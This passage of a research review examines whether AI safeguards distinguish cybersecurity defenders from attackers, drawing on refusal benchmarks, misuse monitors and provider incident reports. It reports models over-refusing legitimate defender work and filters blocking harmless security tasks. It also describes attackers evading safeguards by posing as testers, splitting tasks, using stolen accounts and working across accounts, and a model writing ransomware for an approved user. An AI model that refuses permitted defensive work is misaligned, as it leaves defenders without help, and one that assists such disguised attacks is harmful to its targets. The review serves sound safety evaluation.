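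The researchers support "not sufficient" better than "necessary", since they do not compare their approach with a system that relies only on monitoring over time. But a provider that waited for a pattern before refusing requests for ransomware would act too late. OpenAI also concluded in its threat analysis that the most serious cyber risks are best assessed by looking at whole operations or campaigns, even though its taxonomy classifies individual requests and actions.

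Rating requests separately also ignores evidence that the programmer is a defender. The programmer patches the flaw and then reruns the file that triggers it, which most attackers have no reason to do. But this evidence, like a penetration tester's report, comes after the provider has to decide whether to help with the triggering file.

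## Experiments on how models treat defenders' and attackers' requests

Researchers send requests to models and count the refusals to see how the models behave in practice, which may differ from what providers' written policies intend. Many of these experiments measure only how often models refuse legitimate requests or only how often they fulfill malicious ones. None of the experiments below uses requests from known attackers.

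*CyberSecEval 2* (2024) was an early attempt to count false refusals of security requests. It tested models on prompts that were harmless but might look malicious. Several models refused fewer than 15% of them, but CodeLlama-70B refused 70%.

### Requests from a student defence competition

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied requests from real defenders at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems while professionals try to break in. The researchers, most of them at the AI data and testing company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 exchanges, each a single request and answer, with three 2024 models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

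The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rate also varied with the wording and the task.

| Type of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Contains an offensive term, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Contains no offensive term | 11.2% |
| Claims authorisation or a defensive role | 21.8% |
| Makes no such claim | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making a computer's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
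| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues' data support much weaker conclusions than the three they draw: that offensive vocabulary causes refusals, that claiming authorisation makes refusals more likely, and that models fail to reason about intent.

Campbell (2026) acknowledges in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* that the data include no attackers. The results would therefore be the same whether the models refused 95% of attackers' requests or 12%.

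The requests also count as legitimate because of where the students made them, regardless of their wording. In one refused request, a student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train competitors. That text alone would be good reason for a system to be cautious.

The students also chose their own wording, so it wasn't randomly assigned. Those who wrote "exploit" or "payload" were probably asking for riskier help than those who didn't. People may be more likely to mention authorisation when they know a request sounds bad. The paper compares whatever requests the students happened to write, although it calls those with and without offensive terms semantically equivalent.

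Some of the groups are small. Based on the published percentages, only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained an offensive term, and these accounted for about 36 of the 291 refusals. Most refused requests therefore contained none of the 11 terms on the researchers' list. The highest refusal rate in the paper, 50% for requests with both an offensive term and a claim of authorisation, comes from roughly ten requests.

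Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored each one by the probability that it would rank a random refused request above a random answered one, so guessing scores 0.5. A classifier that knew only whether a request contained offensive terms or claims of authorisation scored 0.572. One that used text embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, scored 0.827. The rarity of such wording helps explain the first classifier's low score, since a word can sharply raise the refusal rate where it appears but still explain few refusals overall if it seldom appears.

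The researchers interpret the higher score as evidence that models refuse requests that are close in meaning to harmful content. But embeddings also capture what the user wants done, so a model that sensibly refused the riskiest tasks could produce the same score. The researchers concede that it is still unclear what the models' boundary represents.

In one experiment, the researchers removed claims of authorisation from requests, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the comparison between different students' requests, but the drop amounts to only about a dozen requests. The paper describes rewriting requests that the models had refused. If the researchers reran only those, chance alone could have lowered the rate, because a model that responds inconsistently could answer some requests it had refused earlier, and the rerun would have included no previously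 answered requests for it to refuse.

The count of refusals is also uncertain, because software found them by searching the answers for set phrases. When three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand, they classed 35% as refusals, while the software classed 50%. One of the phrases it searched for was "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about malware. The 34.3% rate for malware analysis may therefore be too high. Campbell's summary describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, but the paper's definition also includes vague or deflecting answers.

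The study is still reasonable evidence that these older models sometimes refused real defenders, and more often when a request sounded offensive, but it doesn't establish why.

### Requests written to be harmful

Another team at Scale, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), measured how often models fail to refuse misuse requests. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, they report sending 1,849 human-written misuse prompts to six models in September 2026. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and used 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An AI judge counted an answer as a violation if it was attack-oriented and specific enough to act on.

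The worst performer, a model with downloadable weights, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every leading model with private weights stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

A model with these low violation rates could still often refuse defenders, since a model that refused everything would have a rate of 0%. Oathout and colleagues recognise this and count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They also write four versions of a prompt on the same topic to check that a model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. However, the violation rates come only from misuse prompts.

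Prompts written to be harmful may also be easier to recognise than the requests a careful attacker would send. *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* tested nine coding agents on 2,200 requests that sought harmful capabilities without stating harmful intent, and found that safety varied widely.

### Toy targets and real ones

Jones and colleagues' framework asks agents to look at a system before deciding whether to attack it. They also tested whether eight agents did so.

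In one test, the researchers put simple, deliberately flawed pages on their own machine but made them appear at real organisations' web addresses. An agent that looked at the pages could see they were toys. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex still refused every time. Nova 2 Lite refused 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 85%, Gemini 3 Flash 70%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 13% and Nemotron Super 3%.

In another test, researchers inserted realistic flawed pages into copies of live government, healthcare, power-grid and transport websites, so that each copy appeared to be the real site. Under the framework, agents should always refuse to attack such targets. Six of the eight agents refused at most 5% of the time, while GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time and GPT-5.1 Codex 21%. The researchers wanted agents to inspect the site and then refuse, but this happened in only 18 of 800 runs.

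Sonnet 4.5 refused every request involving a toy target and none involving a realistic one. Its error rates for the two groups add up to 2, the worst possible score. GPT-5.2 scored 1.38, and refusing at random would score 1.

The instructions probably explain part of this reversal, because agents often justified continuing by pointing to the professional wording of the realistic tasks. Failure to recognise that the targets were real explains less of it. When the researchers showed the models what they had seen on first visiting the realistic sites, six of the eight correctly judged the site to be real at least 61% of the time, yet they had usually continued with the task.

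These models are several generations old, and the test covered only websites. Still, the test shows that an agent can have the right evidence without using it, so giving a system more context won't necessarily improve its decisions.

### The same request after different conversations

A conversation can also change how a model responds to an identical request. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Request, Different Boundary* with 3R-Bench, a set of 150 questions from the website Security StackExchange. Three experts classed 50 as benign, 50 as ambiguous and 50 as high-risk. The researchers put the questions to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

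The experts classified each question by what it asks for, so its class may not match the intent of the person asking. For example, one question they classed as high-risk came from someone who said they were testing their own website's defences against password guessing.

First, the researchers asked each question with no earlier conversation. They used a balanced subset of 75 questions, so the eight models received 200 requests of each type (25 questions per model). The models fully answered 199 of the benign requests, 144 of the ambiguous ones and 102 of the high-risk ones. If anything short of a full answer counts as a refusal, the false-refusal rate was 0.5% and the missed-misuse rate was 51%.

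The next experiment added an invented history in which the assistant had already refused the same question twice. Across all 50 ambiguous questions, the share of full answers fell from 75.3% to 57.8%. When the invented history showed acceptances instead, the share rose to 81.0%. A smaller repeat reproduced the fall after refusals but not the rise after acceptances.

A mistaken refusal may make further mistaken refusals more likely if a defender asks again in the same conversation. The effect appeared with ambiguous requests, which include much of the work that defenders and attackers share. Clearly benign questions still received full answers in 397 of 400 attempts after invented refusals.

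The last test used an invented history in which the assistant had explained the task, discussed its feasibility and provided a limited proof of concept. The user then asked for another version. The rate of full answers across the three classes fell from 74.2% to 57.2%. When the user also said that the first version had failed, the rate was slightly higher, at 60.3%, but in a repeat of the test this complaint lowered the rate.

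| Condition (75 questions, eight models) | False refusals, benign questions | Missed misuse, high-risk questions | Sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 0.5% | 51% | 0.515 |
| After a request for another version | 10% | 32% | 0.42 |
| After a complaint that the first version failed | 7% | 35% | 0.42 |

The longer conversations made the models stricter and may also have made them slightly better at telling defenders from attackers, since the sum of the error rates fell. But false refusals of defenders' requests rose from almost none to as many as one in ten. A defender checking a patch against several inputs might well make requests like those in the longer conversations.

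The models differed widely around this average. Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 became much stricter after these conversations, while two GPT-5.6 models gave more full answers. Another limitation is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under test, classified the answers, although three experts reviewed 200 of its classifications from the first two tests and confirmed them all.

### Both errors on the same flaws

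Of the existing experiments, *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct answer. It made three separate requests about each of 430 flaws. The first asked the model to find and explain a vulnerability in source code. The second gave it a description of the flaw and asked for a proof of concept, and the third asked for an exploit.

Saebo and colleagues treat every request for analysis as safe and every request for an exploit as risky. Three security experts sorted the proofs of concept into four levels, based on how much more work they estimated it would take to turn a minimal one into an attack.

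| Level | What the proof of concept provides | Number of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows that the flaw is there and reachable | 99 |
| 2 | Gives an attacker some limited control | 58 |
| 3 | Gives an attacker a powerful, reusable capability | 80 |
| 4 | Is already an attack, or needs only trivial changes | 193 |

The crash in the file reader is at level 1, and the stranger's invoice from the online shop is at level 4. So for 45% of these flaws, a defender could not demonstrate the flaw without producing something close to an attack. The share is probably lower for vulnerabilities in general, because most of these flaws came from public collections of vulnerabilities that people already knew how to exploit.

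The levels differ in their usefulness to attackers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash built exploits for 26 of 27 flaws when the researchers gave it a working level 4 proof of concept for each, compared with 15 without them. At level 3, the number rose from 14 to 17 of 24 flaws. A second model, MiMo V2.6 Pro, also did better at both levels.

The main analysis counts levels 1 and 2 as safe, which gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones. It covers seven closed models and three with downloadable weights. Five of the closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The table compares three of these closed models with GLM 5.3, which has downloadable weights, and with a rule that allows analysis and refuses everything else.

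| Model or rule | False refusals | Missed misuse | Sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow analysis, refuse the rest | 26.7% | 0% | 0.267 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6% | 0% | 0.276 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 0% | 0.445 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.4% | 0% | 0.624 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 100% | 1 |

No model beat the simple rule. GPT-6 Astra came closest, refusing 5 of the 430 analysis requests and all 430 requests for a proof of concept, including the 99 at level 1. At least in this test, OpenAI's unclear rule against proof-of-concept exploits also covered inputs that only trigger a flaw.

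Opus 5.5 refused about half of the analysis requests, although Anthropic's October help page says users of its generally available models can find vulnerabilities in their own source code. The safety margin could explain these refusals. In many tasks, the agents could also interact with a running copy of the software, which may have made the work look less like a code review. Saebo and colleagues counted a switch to a weaker model as a refusal and stopped the task there, so a real defender might still have received a useful answer from the weaker model.

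The other two closed models made both kinds of error. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the lower-risk proofs of concept and 13% of the higher-risk ones. Opus 4.8 refused more of the lower-risk ones (93%) than of the higher-risk ones (76%).

Of the closed models' refusals, 99.5% came from the providers' filters or switches to another model. Studies of older models, such as the one by Campbell and colleagues, may therefore be weak evidence of who gets refused now. Almost all of Astra's refusals were immediate, so its filters acted on the request before the model had done any work. Opus 4.8 typically worked for much longer before a filter stopped it. In 12 cases involving Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra, the refusal came after the agent had saved a working proof of concept or exploit.

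The researchers also added realistic context about the user to 50 of the tasks. This changed little for three of the five models, but Opus 5.5 refused more safe requests and GPT-5.6 Terra accepted more risky ones. Like the preamble test by Linder and colleagues, this shows that a stated purpose can affect a decision, but the effect depends on the model. Campbell and colleagues' finding that authorisation backfires therefore does not hold for every model.

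Carrying over work from earlier requests also made little difference to how often the model refused. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 44 of 150 requests when it started each one afresh, and 41 when it could see its earlier work on the same flaw.

Saebo and colleagues ran each request only once per model. They never asked for a patch or a test of one, so their experiment leaves out the last two stages of the find–fix–verify loop. Their boundary between safe and risky is also partly a matter of judgement. Pairs of experts who rated the same proof of concept placed it on opposite sides of the boundary about 18% of the time.

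CyberDualEval compares risky work with safe work rather than attackers with defenders. A model with a perfect score would still refuse a penetration tester who needed an exploit, and would still help an attacker find a flaw.

### What a decisive study would need

Error rates depend heavily on which requests the researchers choose. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every proof-of-concept request in CyberDualEval but fully answered 44 of the 75 questions that Yang and colleagues asked directly. Researchers can therefore learn little about any single system by comparing false refusals in one study with missed misuse in another. They need to test the same models on both defenders' and attackers' requests under the same conditions.

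The requests used in these experiments should come from people whose conduct is known. Defenders' requests could come from competitions, software maintainers and penetration testers with confirmed authorisation. Attackers' requests are harder to obtain. A provider could use records from accounts that investigators have tied to real intrusions, but these records over-represent attackers who were easy to catch. The results would therefore make the two groups look easier to separate than they are.

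The study would need to sample these requests in two ways. A random sample from each group would show how often a system refuses defenders and how often it helps attackers. A matched sample, pairing requests for the same technical job on similar software, would show whether the wording reveals anything about the sender beyond the job itself. If a system refused attackers more often than defenders in the random sample but not in the matched one, it would be recognising dangerous jobs but not who was asking for them.

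To isolate the effect of wording, researchers could randomly add or remove attack-related terms and claims of authorisation while keeping the technical task the same. They would need to run each version several times because models answer inconsistently. Graders who don't know which group sent a request should classify each answer as full help, partial help, a switch to a weaker model or no help.

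The study's tasks should cover the whole repair process, including writing a regression test and checking a patch against new inputs. They should also include penetration testing, reported separately. The study should test current models with their filters on, and record whether defenders finished their repairs and whether attackers got something they could use.

Such a study would need about 300 independent requests from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if a system refused 20% of defenders' matched requests and 30% of attackers'. If the system missed no misuse in 300 attackers' requests, researchers could be 95% confident that its true miss rate was below about 1%, at least for attackers like those in the sample. Finding 300 requests from confirmed attackers would probably be the hard part, and the companies best placed to find them are the ones whose safeguards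 the researchers would be evaluating.

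## Experiments on divided tasks and on monitors that see more than one request

Most of the experiments so far judged one request at a time, so they did not test decomposition, where a task is split into parts and the harm may lie only in the combined answers. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used a benchmark called DecompBench and found that leading agents refused most harmful tasks when asked outright, but refused a much smaller share of the parts when the same tasks were split up.

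Refusing the parts of a divided task is a poor remedy, because other people request the same parts for ordinary reasons. The alternative is a monitor, a second system that reads more of the record and flags possible misuse. A longer record could help defenders because it may show them repairing the flaw, but it also contains more of their suspicious steps.

### The first monitors with a memory

Detectors that read one request at a time did worse on divided tasks than on direct ones in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested whether a detector could tell if a prompt came from a set of exam-style questions that models normally answer or from a set that they refuse. A detector trained for the task scored 0.89 when the prompts disguised a whole question and 0.76 when they contained only parts of one, on a scale where guessing scores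 0.5.

The researchers then gave the detector a memory of up to 30 of each user's most suspicious past requests, which a language model judged together. This raised one model's score from 0.71 to 0.86, but another's only from 0.76 to 0.79. False alarms still rose sharply when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's history. The researchers also assumed that the provider could trace all of a person's requests to one account.

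In the same year, Chen and colleagues developed lightweight sequential monitors, language models that are inexpensive to run and that reread a conversation as it grows to estimate whether it is heading towards a harmful goal. They gave a monitor credit for any flag raised by the time the user had asked for the step that made the goal achievable. A flag on the first message could therefore receive full credit, even if no one had done anything wrong yet.

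### Flags that come too early or too late

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) retested those monitors with a stricter rule. Its benchmark contains about 6,200 simulated conversations between a user, an agent and the agent's tools. A flag counts as timely only if it falls within the "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it takes the step that carries out the overall goal. Reading public information or writing an unsent draft does not open the window, but entering someone's account without permission does. For divided tasks, the window typically lasts 10 messages.

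The table gives results for divided tasks, with each monitor allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful conversations flagged | Flagged in time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judging what the tasks add up to | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
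| Quotations that a first model picks from the conversation | 93% | 50% |
| User messages and tool results, with one of Chen and colleagues' 2025 prompts | 94% | 14% |

Reading the whole conversation clearly helped monitors find divided tasks. The 2025 monitor also scores well on the older measure, but it flagged only about one in seven harmful conversations in time. Even the figures for timely flags are somewhat optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold after seeing the results. Choosing it beforehand lowered the figures by about 12 percentage points on average.

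Almost all the mistimed flags came too early. An early flag still stops an attack, and in 20 of the 21 cases the researchers inspected, something harmful had already appeared in the conversation. But the flags often fell on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. In security work, these steps include finding and reproducing a flaw, which defenders also do. A monitor that reacts to preparation could therefore catch many attackers and still be poor at distinguishing them from defenders.

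Monitors also flagged conversations in which the agent took no harmful action. In one set, the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have taken its first harmful action. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations.

The 78% for a monitor that reads only the current message may overstate how well such a monitor would work in practice. The model that wrote the agent's side of the conversation had access to the harmful goal and sometimes acted on it before the user had asked for the decisive step. A real agent that received only the separate requests would have been less likely to do so.

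The other half of the benchmark covers prompt injection, where the harmful instruction arrives in something the agent reads, such as an email. In this half, the monitor that judged the tasks' combined effect did about as well as guessing, while the one that judged the agent's action caught nearly all the attacks. The benchmark does not test direct harm, in which a single message is harmful by itself.

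Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a different kind of monitor on single requests and long sessions. Their company, Reflection AI, built a small classifier that reads its Beam model's internal activity at every word or word fragment and keeps a running memory of the session. At its more sensitive setting, the classifier caught 79% of harmful single requests and 94% of sessions that contained misuse. Not all of these sessions were divided tasks, and a session gives the monitor many chances to raise a flag.

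Its first flag was more often late than early. In 56% of the 2,828 sessions with misuse, the first flag fell within the first harmful passage. It came before that passage in 10% and after it in 28%, and the remaining 6% got no flag.

### Grouping requests across accounts

A monitor that tracks each account separately fails if the attacker uses several. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

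The researchers hid simulated attacks in harmless traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and flagged 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% and flagged 2.7%. At a hundred to one, the new monitor caught 66% of attacks and the ordinary one caught 55%, and each flagged about 1.5% of harmless conversations. At that rate, either monitor would interrupt about 400 harmless conversations in a stream of 27,200 harmless and 272 harmful ones.

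The harmless traffic in this test came from coding and web-browsing agents, whose users presumably seldom needed what the attackers needed. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage for the monitor. They built 91 simulated cyber tasks that together need 365 pieces of functionality, then generated 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces.

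They explain why a full record may not be enough. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a task. One person may be collecting all three answers, or three strangers may each want one. If the requests, accounts and timing are the same in both cases, the provider can't use the record to tell them apart. To stop a task, the provider has to block at least one part of it, which also blocks harmless users who want that part. If the accounts gave no clue about who was using them, even an ideal monitor would have to refuse 17.5% of the matching harmless requests to stop every attack in this set of tasks.

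Accounts can sometimes help a monitor tell attackers from harmless users. If harmless users keep returning through recognisable accounts and attackers arrive through new ones, the monitor can be strict with newcomers without much effect on everyone else. This would suit a maintainer who has worked on the same project from the same account for years, but not a volunteer who signs up to investigate one flaw. Sun and colleagues also show that the advantage disappears once attackers can keep trying after a block, because they learn what gets through while the provider never learns whether the block was right.

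None of the ten policies tested stopped the attacks while refusing at most 1% of the matching harmless requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated ones. One of the ten was adapted from the monitor that groups requests across accounts. That design did much better in its developers' own test, probably largely because the harmless traffic was different, although the attackers differed too.

### How often monitors flag defenders

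A monitor's false-alarm rate depends on whose harmless work the researchers used to measure it.

| Test | Harmless traffic | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 2026 | Coding and web-browsing agents | 1.5% to 4.3% of conversations |
| Pramod and colleagues | Ordinary tasks with several steps | Up to 10%, by design |
| Sun and colleagues | Generated requests for functions that attackers also need | Target of at most 1% |
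| Alfano and colleagues | Real users' coding sessions | 0.6% of sessions |
| Alfano and colleagues | Security requests from a test of false refusals | 5.7% of requests |
| Alfano and colleagues | Sessions from deployment | 6.9% of sessions |

None of these consists of real defenders finding, fixing and verifying flaws. The 2025 benchmark was even further from such work because its harmless prompts came from exam-style questions. The deployment sessions may include some defenders, but Alfano and colleagues report results by where a session came from, not by what the user was doing.

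Their results still suggest that false-alarm rates from ordinary programming do not predict the rates for security work. With the same settings, the monitor flagged security requests about ten times as often as it flagged coding sessions, even though it has far fewer chances to make a mistake on a single request than in a whole session. If a defender sent ten such requests and the flags were independent, the chance of at least one flag would be about 45%. Three general-purpose language models flagged only 2.3% to 3.3% of these requests and caught nearly as many harmful ones as the monitor did.

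Another weakness is that a language model labeled which passages in the sessions were harmful, under a policy that counts dual-use techniques as harmful only when they serve a malicious purpose. The scores therefore measure how closely the monitor's results match another model's interpretation of the conversation.

### When a defender's record resembles an attack

None of these studies tests whether a longer record helps a defender whose own sequence of requests looks like an attack. The closest evidence comes from Alfano and colleagues, who compared their classifier with a version without its own memory. The two were almost equally good at deciding whether a session contained misuse. The version with memory caught 94.1% of harmful sessions and flagged 5.4% of harmless ones, while the version without it caught 92.7% and flagged 5.3%. Memory helped more with locating the misuse. With it, the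 classifier caught 93% of harmful passages instead of 83%, but also flagged slightly more harmless ones.

This understates the value of context, because Beam's internal activity reflects the earlier conversation and so gave even the version without memory some information about it.

Which requests a monitor keeps may matter more than how many it keeps. The 2025 monitor kept each user's most suspicious requests, and its 2026 successor ranks the requests in a group by suspicion before a language model reads them. If the programmer repairing the file reader were monitored this way, the record would probably include the request for a file that crashes the program but omit the request for a patch, which is the best evidence that the programmer is a defender. The language model would then assess a record missing much of what distinguishes repair from attack.

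Testing the patch could make a defender look more suspicious. While developing the 2026 monitor, Brown and colleagues found that ambiguous examples stayed in its memory too long and caused many false alarms. They responded partly by removing duplicates. But if a programmer checks a patch against twenty variations of the crashing file, those aren't duplicates, and each could still add to the suspicion. Many defenders also study the same flaw on the day it becomes public, so a monitor that looks for similar requests across accounts might wrongly flag them as one campaign.

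A monitor that also counted evidence of repair could treat this programmer better, but only after the programmer had written the patch. Attackers who learned that a patch helped could add one to their own records. For a penetration tester, a longer record may only show more suspicious steps, all part of the same job.

### Several providers, long sessions, delay and storage

Even a monitor that connects all the accounts at one company has no access to the requests an attacker sends to another company's model, or to a model running on the attacker's own computer. Kothamasu and colleagues say that keeping a memory for each user has a weakness, which is that attackers can use different models.

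Long sessions are also hard to monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that classifiers reading a Google model's internal activity took little compute, but those trained on short inputs failed on long ones. Alfano and colleagues trained their classifier on sessions of up to about 220,000 tokens (words or word fragments), and it still became less accurate as more text came before the passage being classified. Agents' security sessions can easily run this long, since an agent may read thousands of lines of code before it finds anything.

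A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each of 100 equally long messages processes 5,050 messages' worth of text, about 50 times as much as a monitor that reads each message once. Pramod and colleagues say the gap is usually smaller in practice. A classifier that reads internal activity avoids most of this computation because the main model has already done it. On four shared processors with 64 simultaneous users, Reflection AI's classifier reduced the amount of text the system could produce by 4.8%. Adding a fifth processor cut that loss to 0.6%. The company can read internal activity only because it runs the model itself, so an outside firm that monitors someone else's model would usually have to work from the text.

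These checks also delay answers. With the shared processors, the typical wait for the first piece of an answer rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, which few users would notice. The monitor that groups requests across accounts adds almost no delay for about 99% of requests, but the rest wait while a language model reads the collected evidence. Defenders would probably face this longer wait more often than other users, because their requests look more suspicious than most.

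Privacy rules may prevent providers from using some of these monitors. A monitor that compares accounts has to keep excerpts from earlier conversations, which a provider cannot do if it has promised a customer not to retain data. Reflection AI's classifier carries only 128 numbers from one step to the next and resets them for each conversation, so it does not need stored transcripts, but it also cannot connect separate conversations. If a provider does keep records, a mistaken flag can lead to a person reading them, and an outsider may then learn about a flaw that isn't yet public before the user repairing it has a patch ready.

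## Reports from deployed systems: disguised attackers and blocked defenders

Researchers simulated nearly all the attackers in those monitoring tests. But providers have published accounts of catching real attackers who were using their models, and security workers have described real work that the providers' safeguards blocked.

### Spies who claimed to be testing defences

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins and estimates that Claude Code did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved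 the most important steps.

The operators first had to get past Claude's training to refuse such work. They said they worked for legitimate security companies and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Their software also gave Claude the work as separate technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. The group relied mostly on standard open-source penetration testing tools, which would not have looked unusual for a tester either.

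Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but doesn't specify which signals it used. Some of the behaviour it describes would be odd for a penetration tester. Claude worked against many organisations at once and sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence. At its peak, the operation sent several requests per second, although a legitimate automated test might do that too. The data theft is stronger evidence of an attack, but it happened only after a break-in.

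The campaign shows that attackers can make substantial progress by imitating testers, but it is weaker evidence that no request-level policy could have stopped them. Anthropic has not published the requests, and its list of what Claude did includes extracting passwords from a victim's database and creating a hidden account for later access. Few defenders other than penetration testers need help with those steps. A stricter filter might have refused to help with them, but it would then have refused testers too.

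### Researchers, bounty hunters and stolen accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the attackers resembled defenders without needing to invent a cover story.

One Chinese-speaking group used Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products and to test exploits on copies of them in its own lab. One line of this research produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. A security company studying the same products would do much the same work. But the group kept its exploits to itself and, in a separate effort, tried to break into the same types of product at government organisations. Two members were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company, so they could have described themselves truthfully and still sounded like legitimate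 researchers.

A member of a criminal collective claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, a provider that saw only the paid vulnerability reports would have had good reason to trust this user.

Other attackers used real customers' accounts. A hacktivist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks ran a campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the provider. The hacktivist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners, so the accounts' histories were a poor guide to who was sending a given request. The hacktivist also used Claude to build a test environment and debug an exploit in a single session, then used the exploit on at least four real websites. Use of a private test system is therefore only modest evidence that someone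 is doing defensive work.

In a less ambiguous case of misuse, a Russian espionage group used Claude to modify its malware whenever a security product detected it. Hardly anyone outside an authorised test would need to do this, and Anthropic prohibits it. The company does not describe how the group worded its requests, so it is unclear whether Claude's safeguards failed to recognise the work or the group disguised it. Either way, Claude evidently still helped, even though a rule that judges individual requests should do relatively well on malware.

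In all these cases, the attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and says the safeguards on those two models greatly reduce what an attacker can do with them. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Fable had been public for less than three of the nine months and Anthropic may have missed some attackers.

Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were notable, not typical. It also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but these include only accounts that its automated safeguards and investigations had found. Nobody can calculate from them how often attackers succeed, because they leave out the attackers Anthropic never noticed.

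The selection of published cases would also make long-term monitoring look effective even if it missed most of the smaller attacks. A campaign against 30 organisations leaves a long record, but someone who asks for help with one crash and then uses another model to finish the attack leaves very little.

### Security work that the safeguards stopped

Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes a blocked request and what happened after the user got approval. In April 2026, Graham Helton asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git hooks. Git tracks changes to code, and hooks are programs it runs automatically at certain points. The system blocked the request as a violation of its cyber rules, linked to an application for looser restrictions, and suggested an older model in the meantime.

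Helton applied, and Anthropic approved the account a few days later for dual-use work but not for ransomware. Helton then asked Claude Code for ransomware, and it complied, although it was supposed to refuse such requests from everyone. Yet before the approval, the system had blocked a question about configuration settings. That block may have been less arbitrary than it sounds, because a feature that runs programs automatically can interest attackers as well as defenders. Complying with the ransomware request is harder to excuse, but Helton was using Opus 4.7, and Anthropic introduced new classifiers with Fable 5 two months later.

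Those classifiers drew complaints as soon as Fable 5 came out in June. In SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, said the model rejected anything even loosely related to security, including "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking it to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. These brief remarks don't include the full requests or a count of how many got through.

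Two instructors from the training organisation SANS tested Fable for weeks. According to SANS, one called it an "easy button" for people whose work didn't involve security. Rob T. Lee, also of SANS, found that Fable passed routine incident response and forensic work to Opus 4.8. A CSO Online article reposted on longform.social suggested that, if broader testing confirmed this, the classifiers might be detecting security as a subject rather than separating harmless requests from malicious ones.

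That may have been intentional. CovertSwarm's *Claude Fable 5*, an article by a penetration-testing company, says Anthropic warned at launch that all cybersecurity queries would trigger the switch to the weaker model. If so, at least some of these users triggered a topic-wide rule that was working as designed. The defenders were refused the stronger model's help whether the classifier made a mistake or the policy was too broad.

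Users of OpenAI's Codex have made similar complaints. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) found dozens of posts reporting false alarms. At the time, flagged requests went to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at security work. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute everything the account sent, even unrelated programming, until the user obtained approval or the restriction ended.

Approval does not seem to have solved the problem. InternetUA reports that security workers described getting a detailed answer one day, a shortened one on another, and a refusal on a third, all for the same request from an approved user. This makes it hard for a team to plan when it needs to confirm a flaw before a deadline.

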